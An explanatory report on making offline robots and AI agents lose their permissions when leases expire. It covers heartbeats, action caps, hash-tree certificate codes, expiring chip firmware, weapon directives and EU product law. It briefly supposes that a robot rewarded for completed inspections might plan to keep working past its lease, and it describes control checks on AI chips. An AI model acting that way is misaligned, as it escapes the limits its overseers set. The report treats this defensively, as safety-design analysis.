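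Deochake's printed algorithm checks only whether a heartbeat is too old, but the tested version also rejected heartbeats dated in the future. Anyone who builds the system needs that second check because the parent can send an explicit stop order, which is itself a heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. Without the check, a child might present the stop order as a heartbeat that never becomes too old.

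### What the 40 seconds depend on

A heartbeat system makes verifiers refuse an agent's requests after its last heartbeat expires. This limits only actions that have to pass a verifier, and it can't stop the agent from running. On the ship, the controllers on the hatches and in the robot's joints could act as verifiers. If the robot's model can drive the motors directly, the robot keeps moving after the last heartbeat has expired.

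The verifier also can't distinguish a parent that the operator has shut down from one whose heartbeats aren't getting through. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, verifiers wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. But a complete loss of contact freezes all the children after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

If the publisher sent the heartbeats from shore, the robot would stop 40 seconds after the ship lost its link. A console on the bridge could send them instead, so that the crew could stop the robot by switching the console off. But the robot would also stop soon after entering a steel tank that blocked the radio. And the console can't act on a revocation that hasn't reached the ship, so the robot would still need a lease from the publisher.

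One remedy is for the parent to sign a supply of heartbeats in advance and hand them over. The parent can't take them back, so the limit grows to the time the supply covers, and Deochake advises keeping that time to a small multiple of *W*max. To cover a 50-day leg, the robot would need 432,000 heartbeats, or about 73 MB. The result would be a 50-day lease, which a single signed end date provides in a few bytes.

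The scheme fails completely if a thief copies the parent's private heartbeat key. The thief can then sign new heartbeats forever, and the only way to stop this is to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, which requires a network. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in a secure chip and can't be extracted. A stolen child key is much less serious because the thief still needs fresh heartbeats from the parent. In a test, the thief and the real child both lost access 13 seconds after the parent stopped.

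Clock drift is another problem at sea. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or about 85 seconds over a 50-day leg, which exceeds the 40-second limit. For isolated systems, Deochake tested a version that numbers the heartbeats instead of dating them. The verifier accepts a heartbeat if its number is higher than the last one received, but only by up to a set amount, such as three.

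This creates two new problems. A hatch controller that doesn't receive every heartbeat itself would refuse a current one from a robot it last saw an hour ago, because the parent has sent 360 since then. The controller also can't tell from the number when the parent sent a heartbeat, so a robot could keep an unused one and present it a month later, and the controller would accept it if no newer one had arrived. Deochake leaves a full analysis of this version to future work.

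Cutting off every agent below a parent may also go too far. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) point out in *VERA* that an agent may have permission from two parents and should keep working if only one withdraws it. When they replayed recorded agent workflows, a rule that revoked everything downstream would have cut off such an agent in 320 cases. The robot might work for both the ship's crew and an outside surveyor. With heartbeats, it would need a separate credential from each, because a credential is tied to one parent.

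### Counting actions instead of days

The agents in the heartbeat test made about four calls a second, so they could make about 160 in a 40-second window. A faster agent could make thousands. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) suggests limiting the number of actions a permission allows as well as how long it lasts. If a permission covers only 50 actions, the damage is limited even when the revocation arrives late. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls revocation "largely unsolved" for permissions that agents pass on to other agents offline.

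*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) works out the difference by treating revocation as a cache coherence problem. Processors keep their own copies of data from shared memory, and when one processor changes the original, the other copies become out of date. An agent's permission is also a copy of an authority's earlier decision. Revocation changes that decision, but the agent keeps using its copy.

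An agent that performs *v* actions per unit of time under a lease of length *T* can perform up to *v* × *T* actions after a revocation, so the possible damage grows with its speed. If the permission instead covers *n* actions, the agent has to ask the authority for more after the *n*th, and the authority refuses because it has revoked the permission. An agent that had used *k* actions before the revocation can perform at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it runs.

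Parakhin simulated four methods in three settings and measured the average number of actions taken after a revocation. The simulation runs in time steps called ticks.

| Method | One fast sales agent | Ten slower banking agents | Five agents behaving abnormally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify agents at once | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,951 |
| Check at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
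| Limit on actions | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent performed 100 actions per tick with either a 60-tick lease or a limit of 50 actions, so the results of 6,000 and 50 actions follow from the settings. A much shorter lease would have restricted the agent just as well, but a designer can set an action limit without knowing how fast the agent will work.

With the slower banking agents, the action limit did no better than the lease. Each agent took a long time to use up its limit of 60 actions. In the third setting, the lease lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation only 300, so no lease could have expired, and the comparison provides little evidence about leases of a sensible length.

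An action limit suits the robot because it doesn't require a clock. The robot enters four tanks a day, so it needs 200 entries for a 50-day leg. With that limit, a robot that never reconnects will, on average, make at most as many dangerous entries under the old gas limit as it would on one 50-day leg. Switching the robot off for 20 days doesn't give it any extra entries.

But a robot that enters only one tank a month could make its 200 entries last more than 16 years. By then its sensors, its rules and perhaps the ship's cargo would be quite different from what the publisher had in mind. The publisher should set both limits, for example 200 entries or 75 days, whichever comes first. An attacker who can reset the clock would still be limited to 200 entries.

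The count has to be stored where an attacker can't reset it, like the version number that blocks rollbacks. It also has to be kept in one place, because if each of ten hatch controllers allowed 200 entries, the robot could make 2,000. Parakhin's limit likewise applies to each permission separately, so a group of agents can do more in total than any one permission allows.

Limiting the number of actions doesn't limit the harm each one does. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose its remaining actions to cause the most damage, and that withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already learned. For agents that control physical equipment, South recommends permissions with built-in physical limits, such as a maximum water pressure, and human approval for anything beyond them. On the ship, caps on the number of tank entries and on the robot's speed and force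 near people would together give the publisher a rough upper limit on the harm.

### Certificates loaded years ahead

Makers of connected cars have worked on a similar problem. Some cars broadcast their position and speed by radio so that nearby cars can avoid a collision. Each car signs its messages, and other cars check its certificate. The car changes certificates often to make tracking harder. A typical design gives it 20 certificates for each week, so a three-year supply is 3,120.

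A car may rarely be online, so it's convenient to load its whole supply of certificates in advance. But a car with stolen keys or a faulty transmitter would then have valid certificates for up to three years. Several designs solve this by encrypting each period's certificates separately. The car carries them all from the start but can use each period's certificates only after it receives a short code for that period, and a revoked car gets no further codes.

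Sending a separate code to every car would take a lot of bandwidth. A design that uses a binary hash tree needs only a short broadcast. For a fleet of 1,024 robots, it would work like this:

1. For each month, the publisher picks a random 16-byte number and puts it at the top of the tree. Hashing it in two different ways gives two numbers on the level below, and each of those gives two more. After ten levels there are 1,024 numbers, one for each robot.
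2. The publisher encrypts each robot's certificates for that month with the robot's own number and loads them in advance.
3. If every robot is in good standing, the publisher broadcasts the top number at the start of the month. Each robot calculates its own number from it.
4. If the publisher has revoked one robot, it keeps the top number secret. It broadcasts the ten numbers that branch off the path from the top to that robot. The first covers half of the fleet, the second a quarter, and so on, down to a single neighbour.

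The other 1,023 robots can each calculate their number from one of the ten. The revoked robot can't, because nobody can reverse a hash to get from a number lower in the tree to one above it. The ten numbers take up 160 bytes, plus a little more to record their positions in the tree.

A message of that size fits through almost any link, and the publisher doesn't need a reply. The codes don't have to be secret once the month begins, so anyone may pass them on. If the robot has no receiver, somebody ashore could read its 32-character code to the bridge over the phone, and a crew member could type it in.

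This is safer than an ordinary lease in one respect. An attacker who takes over the robot's software can make it ignore an end date, but can't make it use a certificate it can't decrypt. The hatch controllers still need a roughly correct clock, since they have to refuse last month's certificates. A robot that misses the broadcast also loses its access, just as a revoked one does. The publisher could send codes two months early to prevent this, but a revocation might then take two months to work.

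### Chips whose rules expire

A hatch controller can refuse the robot, but an AI model that runs by itself on a computer may not need anyone's cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the AI chip. A second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the chip, would control what the chip may compute, using rules stored in its firmware. The paper focuses on large data centres and agreements between states, but its method for keeping rules current would work on any device with such a chip.

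Each firmware update would expire after a set period, such as three months, measured by an onboard clock. If no new update arrived in time, the chip would lock itself. A more advanced chip could instead fall back to a permanent set of baseline rules that allowed only small computations, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first. They suggest lifetimes of about a month for the earliest versions, when bugs are likely, and longer ones as the firmware matures.

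The expiry date removes the owner's choice about whether to update. Without it, owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom, and the rules could in effect only get looser. A shipping company might likewise install a version that lets the robot work faster and put off the one with the stricter gas limit.

A forced expiry also gives a lot of power to whoever signs the updates. In the proposal, every state in a small group would have to approve a change to the rules, so a single state could refuse to sign anything until every chip locked. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the existing rules. A fleet operator worried that the publisher may go out of business could ask for a similar arrangement.

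If old rules can be extended, chips may again be unable to tell that newer ones exist. For example, all the states might agree on stricter rules, and one of them might then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to block an extension. The chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping the signing keys in devices that number everything they sign and refuse to approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to later research.

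### Mines that stop working by themselves

An army can't recall a land mine it has dropped from an aircraft, and the mine can kill people long after the war ends. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), an international treaty on mines and booby-traps, therefore requires some mines to disable themselves. It distinguishes self-destruction, in which a mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because a part it needs, such as a battery, is permanently used up.

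Anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance, such as by artillery or aircraft, must have both self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, with limited exceptions such as mines inside a marked, fenced and guarded area. For remotely delivered mines against vehicles, the treaty requires similar mechanisms only as far as feasible and gives no figures.

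If an army dropped 100,000 of these anti-personnel mines, up to 10,000 could remain after 30 days and up to 100 could still work after 120. If the first mechanism only just meets its target, the second has to disable 99% of the mines the first missed. That is realistic only if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons, as with a battery that runs down even if the timer is broken.

Mines may fail to self-destruct more often in the field than the specification allows. US forces used self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the treaty set these figures, and GAO (2002) later reviewed their use. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, explains in *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* that the reported failure rate of 0.01% would have left about 12 live mines out of 118,000. GAO found a higher failure rate than expected. The Department of Defense objected that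 a draft of GAO's report confused mines with other unexploded ammunition and so made the mines look less reliable than they were.

A robot's lease can fail too, through a software bug or a stopped clock. If that happens on 1% of robots and 5% never reconnect, about five in 10,000 will keep their old permissions indefinitely. A backup that worked on 99% of those would reduce this to one in 200,000, if the same fault didn't disable both the lease and the backup.

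The backup could be a small non-rechargeable cell that holds the motor switch closed and runs down after about four months. It would need no clock, signature or software. Its life would vary with the temperature in the holds, so the manufacturer would have to allow a wide margin. Unlike a mine, the robot has an owner who wants it to keep working, and a crew member could fit a new cell in a few minutes. The manufacturer would therefore have to seal the cell in and have a technician replace it at each service.

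## What should a device do when its permission runs out?

When the robot's backup cell runs down, the motors stop wherever the robot is. That does no harm if it's on its charging dock, but if it's at the bottom of a ballast tank, a crew member may have to climb in and fetch it. Sailors die in such tanks because the air can be poisonous or short of oxygen, and the shipping company bought the robot partly to avoid sending people into them.

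A machine that acts in the world may directly injure someone whether it stops or carries on, unlike a browser that can't check a certificate. If an infusion pump stopped delivering a heart drug because its drug library had expired, the patient could die. If it carried on with the old library, a nurse might miss a warning, which is a much smaller risk. But if a robot's gas limit is dangerous, carrying on is the greater risk.

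### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *q* be the share of expired permissions that the operator had really withdrawn. The rest expired only because no renewal got through. Let *H* be the average harm if the device carries on under a withdrawn permission, and *S* the cost of stopping. Carrying on costs *q* × *H* per expiry on average, while stopping costs *S* every time, so the device should stop if:

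*q* × *H* > *S*

Suppose the operator had withdrawn one in every 100 expired permissions, and entering tanks under withdrawn rules would do $2 million of harm on average. Continuing to enter tanks would then cost an average of $20,000 per expiry. If postponing the inspections costs $5,000, the robot should stop entering tanks. It should keep its gas alarm on, because outdated settings might cause $10,000 of needless interruptions, or an average of $100 per expiry, while switching the alarm off could lead to a death.

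A real operator would know *q* only roughly. But *H* and *S* differ so much between tasks that a single answer for the whole robot is bound to be wrong for some tasks.

### A separate lease for each kind of action

The publisher can instead rank the robot's actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo the harm, and give each action its own lease. The table uses the 75-day and 20-day leases from the earlier example and assumes four tank entries a day.

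| Action | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Lease | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A wrong reading | Yes, by measuring again | No end date | The cameras and gas alarm stay on |
| Report | The crew trusts outdated advice | Yes, until someone acts on it | No end date | The robot gives readings, marks the rules as expired and no longer calls a tank safe |
| Move around open holds | It hits somebody | No | 75 days | It drives slowly to its dock and parks |
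| Open a hatch | Gas escapes, or someone falls in | Only partly | 20 days | It opens no more hatches, except to get out |
| Enter a tank | An explosion | No | 20 days or 80 entries | It leaves the tank and doesn't go back in |
| Operate a valve | Flooding or an oil spill | No | None, because the rules forbid it | Nothing changes |

The leases limit what the robot may start, but the robot also needs a permanent permission to finish safely. If its certificate expires while it's in a tank with the hatch closed, a hatch controller that refuses every expired certificate would lock it in. The controller should refuse to let a robot with an expired certificate enter, but still open from the inside. Before each entry, the robot should also check that enough of the lease remains for the whole inspection and the drive out.

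How the device stops also matters. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to rest but leaves the power on. A robot halfway up a ladder could fall on somebody after a category 0 stop, so when its lease ends, it should return to the dock and then make a category 1 stop. The backup cell lasts about four months, so it would normally cut the power only after the robot had been parked for weeks.

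Driving to a safe place can itself be dangerous. A Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. If a robot has just hit something, or can't tell what is around it, it should stay where it is and sound an alarm.

### Drones that lose their control link

Drone makers have had to solve a similar problem. When a typical camera drone loses its pilot's signal, it returns to its takeoff point, hovers or lands, depending on a setting the pilot chose before the flight. If the drone should return but doesn't know its position, ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, lands it. Operators of larger drones agree on a lost-link route in advance, and the drone can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that it has lost its link.

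These procedures can fail. In August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have turned back, but a software fault kept it flying, and it entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Its operators regained control from another ground station about half an hour later. Emergency code rarely runs, so the robot's manufacturer should let the crew test it, for example by deliberately ending the lease on a quiet day in port.

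A drone reacts to a lost link within seconds because it depends on the pilot's continuing control. The ship's robot is out of contact for weeks, so it should respond when its lease ends, not when it loses its link. For agents that keep working offline, Meyer and Larmanjat recommend fixed interlocks, checkers that force a machine into a safe state if, for example, a robotic arm tries to move outside its permitted range. In one of their examples, a drone rewarded for short flights might plan a route through a restricted zone. A robot rewarded for completed inspections might likewise plan to keep working after its lease expires, so the manufacturer should build the end-of-lease behaviour into the interlock, outside the model's control.

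### Flying with an expired database

Aircraft carry a rule set, called a navigation database, that goes out of date every 28 days. According to a handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it can include airports, runways, radio frequencies and special-use airspace. The aircraft can still fly after the database expires.

Whether the pilot may use old data depends on the phase of flight. According to Flying's *Can You Fly With Expired GPS Database?*, a pilot can use it en route after checking it against a current source, such as paper charts, but can't use it for a GPS approach, in which instruments guide the aircraft down towards the runway. Flying's *Is Expired Data Usable?* gives a less strict reading of the FAA's guidance, allowing an approach if nobody has amended the procedure since the database expired. Both answers may be right for different aircraft, because an aircraft's flight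 manual can set tighter limits, as Flying's *Is Your Data Dated* points out.

Expired data stays usable only if a person compares it with something current. A ship's crew could do this for the robot by phoning the publisher to ask whether the rules have changed.

Such checks can miss a change in the location of a waypoint, one of the fixed points that make up a route. An FAA official told a meeting in 2001 that pilots should compare waypoint names, and that the FAA had never intended them to verify coordinates. If the authorities move a waypoint but keep its name, the old database passes the check and sends the aircraft to the wrong place. The Air Line Pilots Association objected in *Use of Charts to Validate NAV Database Information* that pilots can't verify the latitude and longitude of many points from their charts. The union wanted the FAA to follow international guidance and ban moving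 a point without renaming it.

The robot's publisher could easily adopt that rule. If version 13 changes the gas limit, the limit should also get a new name. An engineer who reads the old name over the phone will then find out that the limit is no longer valid, even if nobody compares the figures.

### Weapons that lose communications

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, set rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft, its designers had to make sure that it wouldn't choose and attack new targets after communications failed, though it could still attack those an operator had already approved. The rule for the robot in the tank is similar, since it lets the robot finish only what it has already started.

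The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version and dropped the sentence about lost communications. It requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If an enemy is jamming the link, the weapon can't get that input, so it has to end the attack.

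In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) points out that the limit on area is new. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the military can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. But the directive doesn't say how many hours or kilometres are acceptable, so a commander could set very wide limits.

Dropping the lost-communications rule makes less difference than it seems to. A weapon that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so under either version senior officials must generally approve it before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts a wider range of defensive weapons from this review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent case. The 2023 version also lists jamming as a possible cause of failure, but Scharre notes that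 it requires only that failures be kept to an acceptable level, because a weapon that never attacked anything would be useless.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, the department doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is still the best guide. It wouldn't apply to the ship's robot, which is unarmed, or to the self-deactivating mines, which it excludes.

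### DJI's switch from fences to warnings

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, relaxed a limit on drones already in use. It had programmed virtual fences around airports since 2013 and later added other zones, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). From 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced its own US map with official FAA data and turned the no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots see a warning but can still fly. DJI had made similar changes in Europe in 2024, and in November DJI (2025) extended them to all its remaining markets, citing the principle that operators are responsible for their own flights.

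There is a reasonable case for the change. A fence based on an old map can keep a pilot out of airspace that has since opened, and it lacks any restrictions issued since the drone's last update. The pilot can look up the current rules. Warnings also let a rescue team fly near an airport when it has permission.

The risk is that some pilots will ignore the warnings. Engadget reports that in the week before the US change, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and temporarily put it out of service. The fences were still in force then, so the collision isn't evidence that removing them caused harm. It does suggest that a stored map gave limited protection.

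DJI's approach depends on a pilot who reads the warning. A robot alone in a tank has nobody to warn, so replacing its gas limit with a warning would effectively remove the limit. A warning might be enough for movement in an open hold with a crew member nearby.

### Jamming as an off switch

If a device stops when renewals stop, anyone who can block the renewals can switch it off, which is a serious objection to leases on anything an enemy wants to disable. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the V2U, a Russian munition built to work where the enemy jams radio control. Jamming gives weapon makers a reason to do without a radio link, and then nobody can recall the weapon.

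The attack is easier when the lease is shorter. With the 40-second heartbeats, a cheap jammer near the robot could stop it in under a minute. The 75-day lease is much harder to attack. If the ship alternates between 10 and 50 days at sea and renews in every port, blocking one renewal won't make the lease expire, because the next port call comes at most 60 days after the last renewal. The attacker would have to block two renewals in a row, with the second just before a 50-day leg. The 20-day lease for tanks is easier to disrupt, and the robot loses ten days of tank work for each blocked renewal.

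Having more than one way to deliver a renewal also helps. An attacker who jams the port's wireless network can't easily stop the chief engineer from carrying a memory stick aboard or typing in a short code given over the phone. But a crew member who wants to disable the robot can unplug its antenna and get rid of the stick.

Failing open wouldn't solve the problem either, because a thief with a stolen key could then jam the revocation. The publisher has to decide whether successful jamming should end the robot's permissions or preserve them. Ending them is clearly better for tank entries, since the attacker gains only a delay. It would be worse for the gas alarm, so the alarm's permission has no end date. A weapon defending a ship from missiles is the hardest case, because people could die whether it stops or keeps operating, and a longer lease reduces the first risk only by increasing the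 second.

### Owners who remove the limits

A lease that strands people gives them a reason to bypass it. In Poland, trains made by Newag refused to start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired security researchers, who reported in 2023 that the software contained hidden locks, some of which would activate if a train stood for several days at a competitor's workshop. The researchers got the trains running again. Newag denies installing the locks, but the case shows why an owner may distrust any machine that can disable itself, and how a determined owner can get around the restriction.

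A local override gives the crew a legitimate way to keep using the robot after its lease ends. US flight rules similarly let the pilot in command break them as far as an emergency needing immediate action requires, but the pilot must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. On the ship, the captain could have a physical key that lets the robot move around the open holds at half speed for 24 hours each time it is used after the lease ends. The robot would record who used the key and why, and send the record ashore at the next contact. If the robot accepts at most five overrides per voyage, the captain can add no more than five days of movement.

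The captain alone should never be able to extend the override to tank entries, because the captain may not know that the gas limit was wrong. The crew could ask the publisher for the current limit and measure the air with a separate meter, as a pilot checks an old database against a new chart.

A log discourages misuse only if somebody reads it, and a robot that never reconnects can't send its log to anyone. Captains may come to use all five overrides on every voyage. The key also helps a thief already aboard. The cap limits the damage in each case, as long as the robot keeps the count in memory the crew can't reset and starts a new count only after contact with the publisher.

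The robot should keep its red emergency button whatever its leases allow, and stopping it should not require a key. The 2012 directive let the military use certain defensive weapons without special approval only if people were present. Scharre explains that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version dropped the requirement that people be present, so an operator may now depend on a network link to intervene.

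### Makers that go out of business

In December 2024, Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children called Moxie, told customers that it was closing after a funding round had collapsed. Moxie's conversations depended on a language model on remote servers, so parents had to explain to their children that the robot would soon stop talking. Moxie had no lease and nobody had found it dangerous, but a lease that only one company can renew would fail in the same way if that company closed.

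Some Moxies kept working because Embodied's engineers released OpenMoxie, software that owners could run on a computer at home. The robot first needed a final update from the company, so a Moxie that stayed switched off until the servers closed could miss it. Parents also had to set up and maintain a service that the company had run for them.

An industrial buyer can prepare for this by asking the publisher to put a renewal key in escrow, meaning that a third party holds the key and may use it only under agreed conditions. For the robot, the third party could be a classification society, an organisation that inspects and certifies ships. If the publisher went bankrupt or issued nothing for 60 days, the society could start signing renewals. The robot's root file would list this key separately and allow the society to use it to extend existing permissions but not to write new rules.

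Splitting the key among several holders protects it against theft but makes renewals less dependable. If each of three holders independently responds 95% of the time, renewals succeed 99.3% of the time when two signatures are required, but only 86% of the time when all three are.

The escrow holder can keep the rules in force as long as its renewals reach the ship, but it probably can't tell whether the rules are still safe. After the publisher closes, there may be nobody collecting accident reports or testing the gas sensor in the cold, so the society could keep renewing a dangerous limit for years. The escrow key should therefore cover movement in the open holds but not tank entries, unless the society also takes on the safety work and somebody pays for it.

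If no renewal ever arrives, the robot can still observe and report, because those permissions don't expire. It can watch a hold from its dock and warn the crew about gas, so the owner loses less and has less reason to tamper with it. But gas sensors drift as they age, and after a few years without calibration the crew may be relying on an alarm that no longer works. The robot should show the date of its last calibration next to every reading.

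Military buyers are likely to want the renewal keys for themselves. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. A lease that the manufacturer could end by declining to renew it would conflict with this requirement. If the armed forces sign the renewals, they can keep doing so after the manufacturer goes bankrupt. But a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault would then have to persuade them to stop renewing.

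## Who must keep offline devices current, and for how long?

Armed forces can negotiate over who holds the renewal keys, but most other buyers depend on what the law requires of the manufacturer. For the ship's robot, the questions are who has to act, for how long, and what they owe if nobody can reach the device. Legislators have addressed the first two in some detail but have said very little about the third.

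| Law | Who must act | For how long | If nobody can reach the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | No end date | No specific rule |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of a product that connects to a device or network | The product's expected life, normally at least five years | No specific rule |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker, by paying compensation | Generally ten years from the product's first sale | No liability for a missing update outside the maker's control |
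| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | The vehicle maker | Until the last vehicle of that type is out of use | No specific rule |
| UK product security rules | The maker of a consumer product that can go online | As long as the maker has promised | No specific rule |
| US vehicle safety law | The vehicle maker | Free repairs for 15 years after the first sale | The maker must notify the owner, who can ignore the notice |

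### The duty to recall an AI system

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers (the organisations using the system). If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

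Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal only keeps a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, so it does nothing about a robot already at sea. The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to" get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. A signed stop order therefore counts as a recall measure, even if the provider sends it to a ship without a link and the robot keeps working. But Article 20 requires the "necessary" action, and a regulator could well decide that the provider should also have phoned the captain.

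Article 20 doesn't apply yet. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as managing road traffic or the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a model. If a hospital pump with high-risk AI first goes on sale in July 2028, its maker can keep selling the same design for years without Article 20 applying to any of the pumps. It is unsettled whether a new rule set counts as a significant design change.

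The ship's robot will probably never come under Article 20, because it is a machine. The Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products governed mainly by their own sector's laws. The European Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect certain articles of the AI Act, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but Article 20 isn't one of them.

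The Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap with its own duty to correct, withdraw or recall, which applies from January 2027. However, it excludes machinery installed on board seagoing ships. A robot that runs on rails welded into the hold would probably count as installed, but one that the crew can carry ashore may not.

The new machinery requirements will also apply only to high-risk AI, for example AI that is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, AI meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A model that drives a heavy machine around a crew could easily qualify, even if the manufacturer keeps the gas limit in an ordinary checker and argues that the model only plans routes.

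### Security updates for a product's expected life

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, even indirectly. The robot exchanges messages with the hatch controllers, so the Act applies to it even if it never goes online. The Act exempts equipment under the EU's marine equipment directive, which covers items that ships must carry under international conventions, such as lifeboats. That exemption probably doesn't apply to an inspection robot.

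From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long they expect the product to be in use. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. According to the Act's introductory text, industrial products often stay in use much longer, so a manufacturer that advertises a robot for 20 years of work would struggle to justify five years of support. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where feasible, the product must also notify its user when support ends, which an offline robot can do from its own clock.

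Each security update has to stay available for ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. This helps devices that reconnect late, but a robot that has missed several root rotations also needs every root file in between, which the Act doesn't mention. If a manufacturer kept the update but deleted those files, the robot couldn't accept it. The manufacturer would then arguably breach the separate requirement to have a secure way of distributing updates.

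The manufacturer must offer the update but doesn't have to make sure that anyone installs it. The Act generally expects automatic updates for consumer products, but not in industrial settings where they could interrupt operations. That exception was meant for factories, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that is climbing a ladder when an update arrives.

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also inform affected users. These requirements cover even products sold before the rest of the Act takes effect, including robots now at sea.

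For severe security incidents, the introductory text suggests publishing the information on a website, or contacting users directly if the manufacturer can and the risk justifies it. A web page is little use to a crew that doesn't know to check it. The register of ships suggested earlier for recalls would let the manufacturer contact crews directly, but the Act doesn't require such a register.

The Cyber Resilience Act's biggest limitation for the robot is that its update duties concern only cybersecurity. The manufacturer has to act if a thief steals the rules key, but the Act doesn't oblige it to issue version 13 to fix version 12's faulty gas limit, because no attacker is involved. Any duty to issue that update has to come from safety law.

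A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, "by any means available and to the extent possible", its users. The Act also encourages manufacturers to release their source code when support ends, so that someone else can fix flaws. It doesn't require them to hand over their signing keys, and a robot that checks signatures will reject any fix that isn't signed with the right key.

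### Compensation for a missing update

The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. It applies to products that first reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each EU country must write it into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's version covers apps, software and AI systems from that date.

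According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because it lacks a software update that was under the manufacturer's control, or because the manufacturer failed to deal with a security flaw.

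The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to issue updates. Its introductory text also says that manufacturers shouldn't be liable when the supply or installation of an update is beyond their control, for example because the owner didn't install it. Most disputes about offline devices will centre on that exception.

Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A robot that works for 20 years will therefore be outside these rules for about half that time, when its sensors are oldest and its manufacturer is least likely to be in business.

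### Cars and household products

Cars have their own EU rules, based on two UN regulations that became compulsory for all new vehicles in July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor and manage cyber risks until no vehicle of the type is still in operation. This is the longest period for security work set by any law in the table.

Regulation 156 covers how vehicle manufacturers carry out software updates. They must identify which vehicles need an update, check that it suits each vehicle's last known configuration, and tell the owner what it changes. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. The regulation doesn't specify when a manufacturer must issue an update or what share of vehicles must receive it.

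Since April 2024, the UK has required makers of consumer products that can connect to the internet or a network to publish the date until which they will provide security updates. The rules set no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising a very short one. They also don't cover products sold only to businesses, such as the ship's robot. A published date lets buyers compare products, but the study of routers showed that even a product in support may not get its fixes.

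### The United States

No general US law requires makers of industrial robots to keep the robots' software current. Duties depend on the type of product. Carmakers have the recall duties described earlier. Makers of consumer products must report serious hazards, and the government can order a recall.

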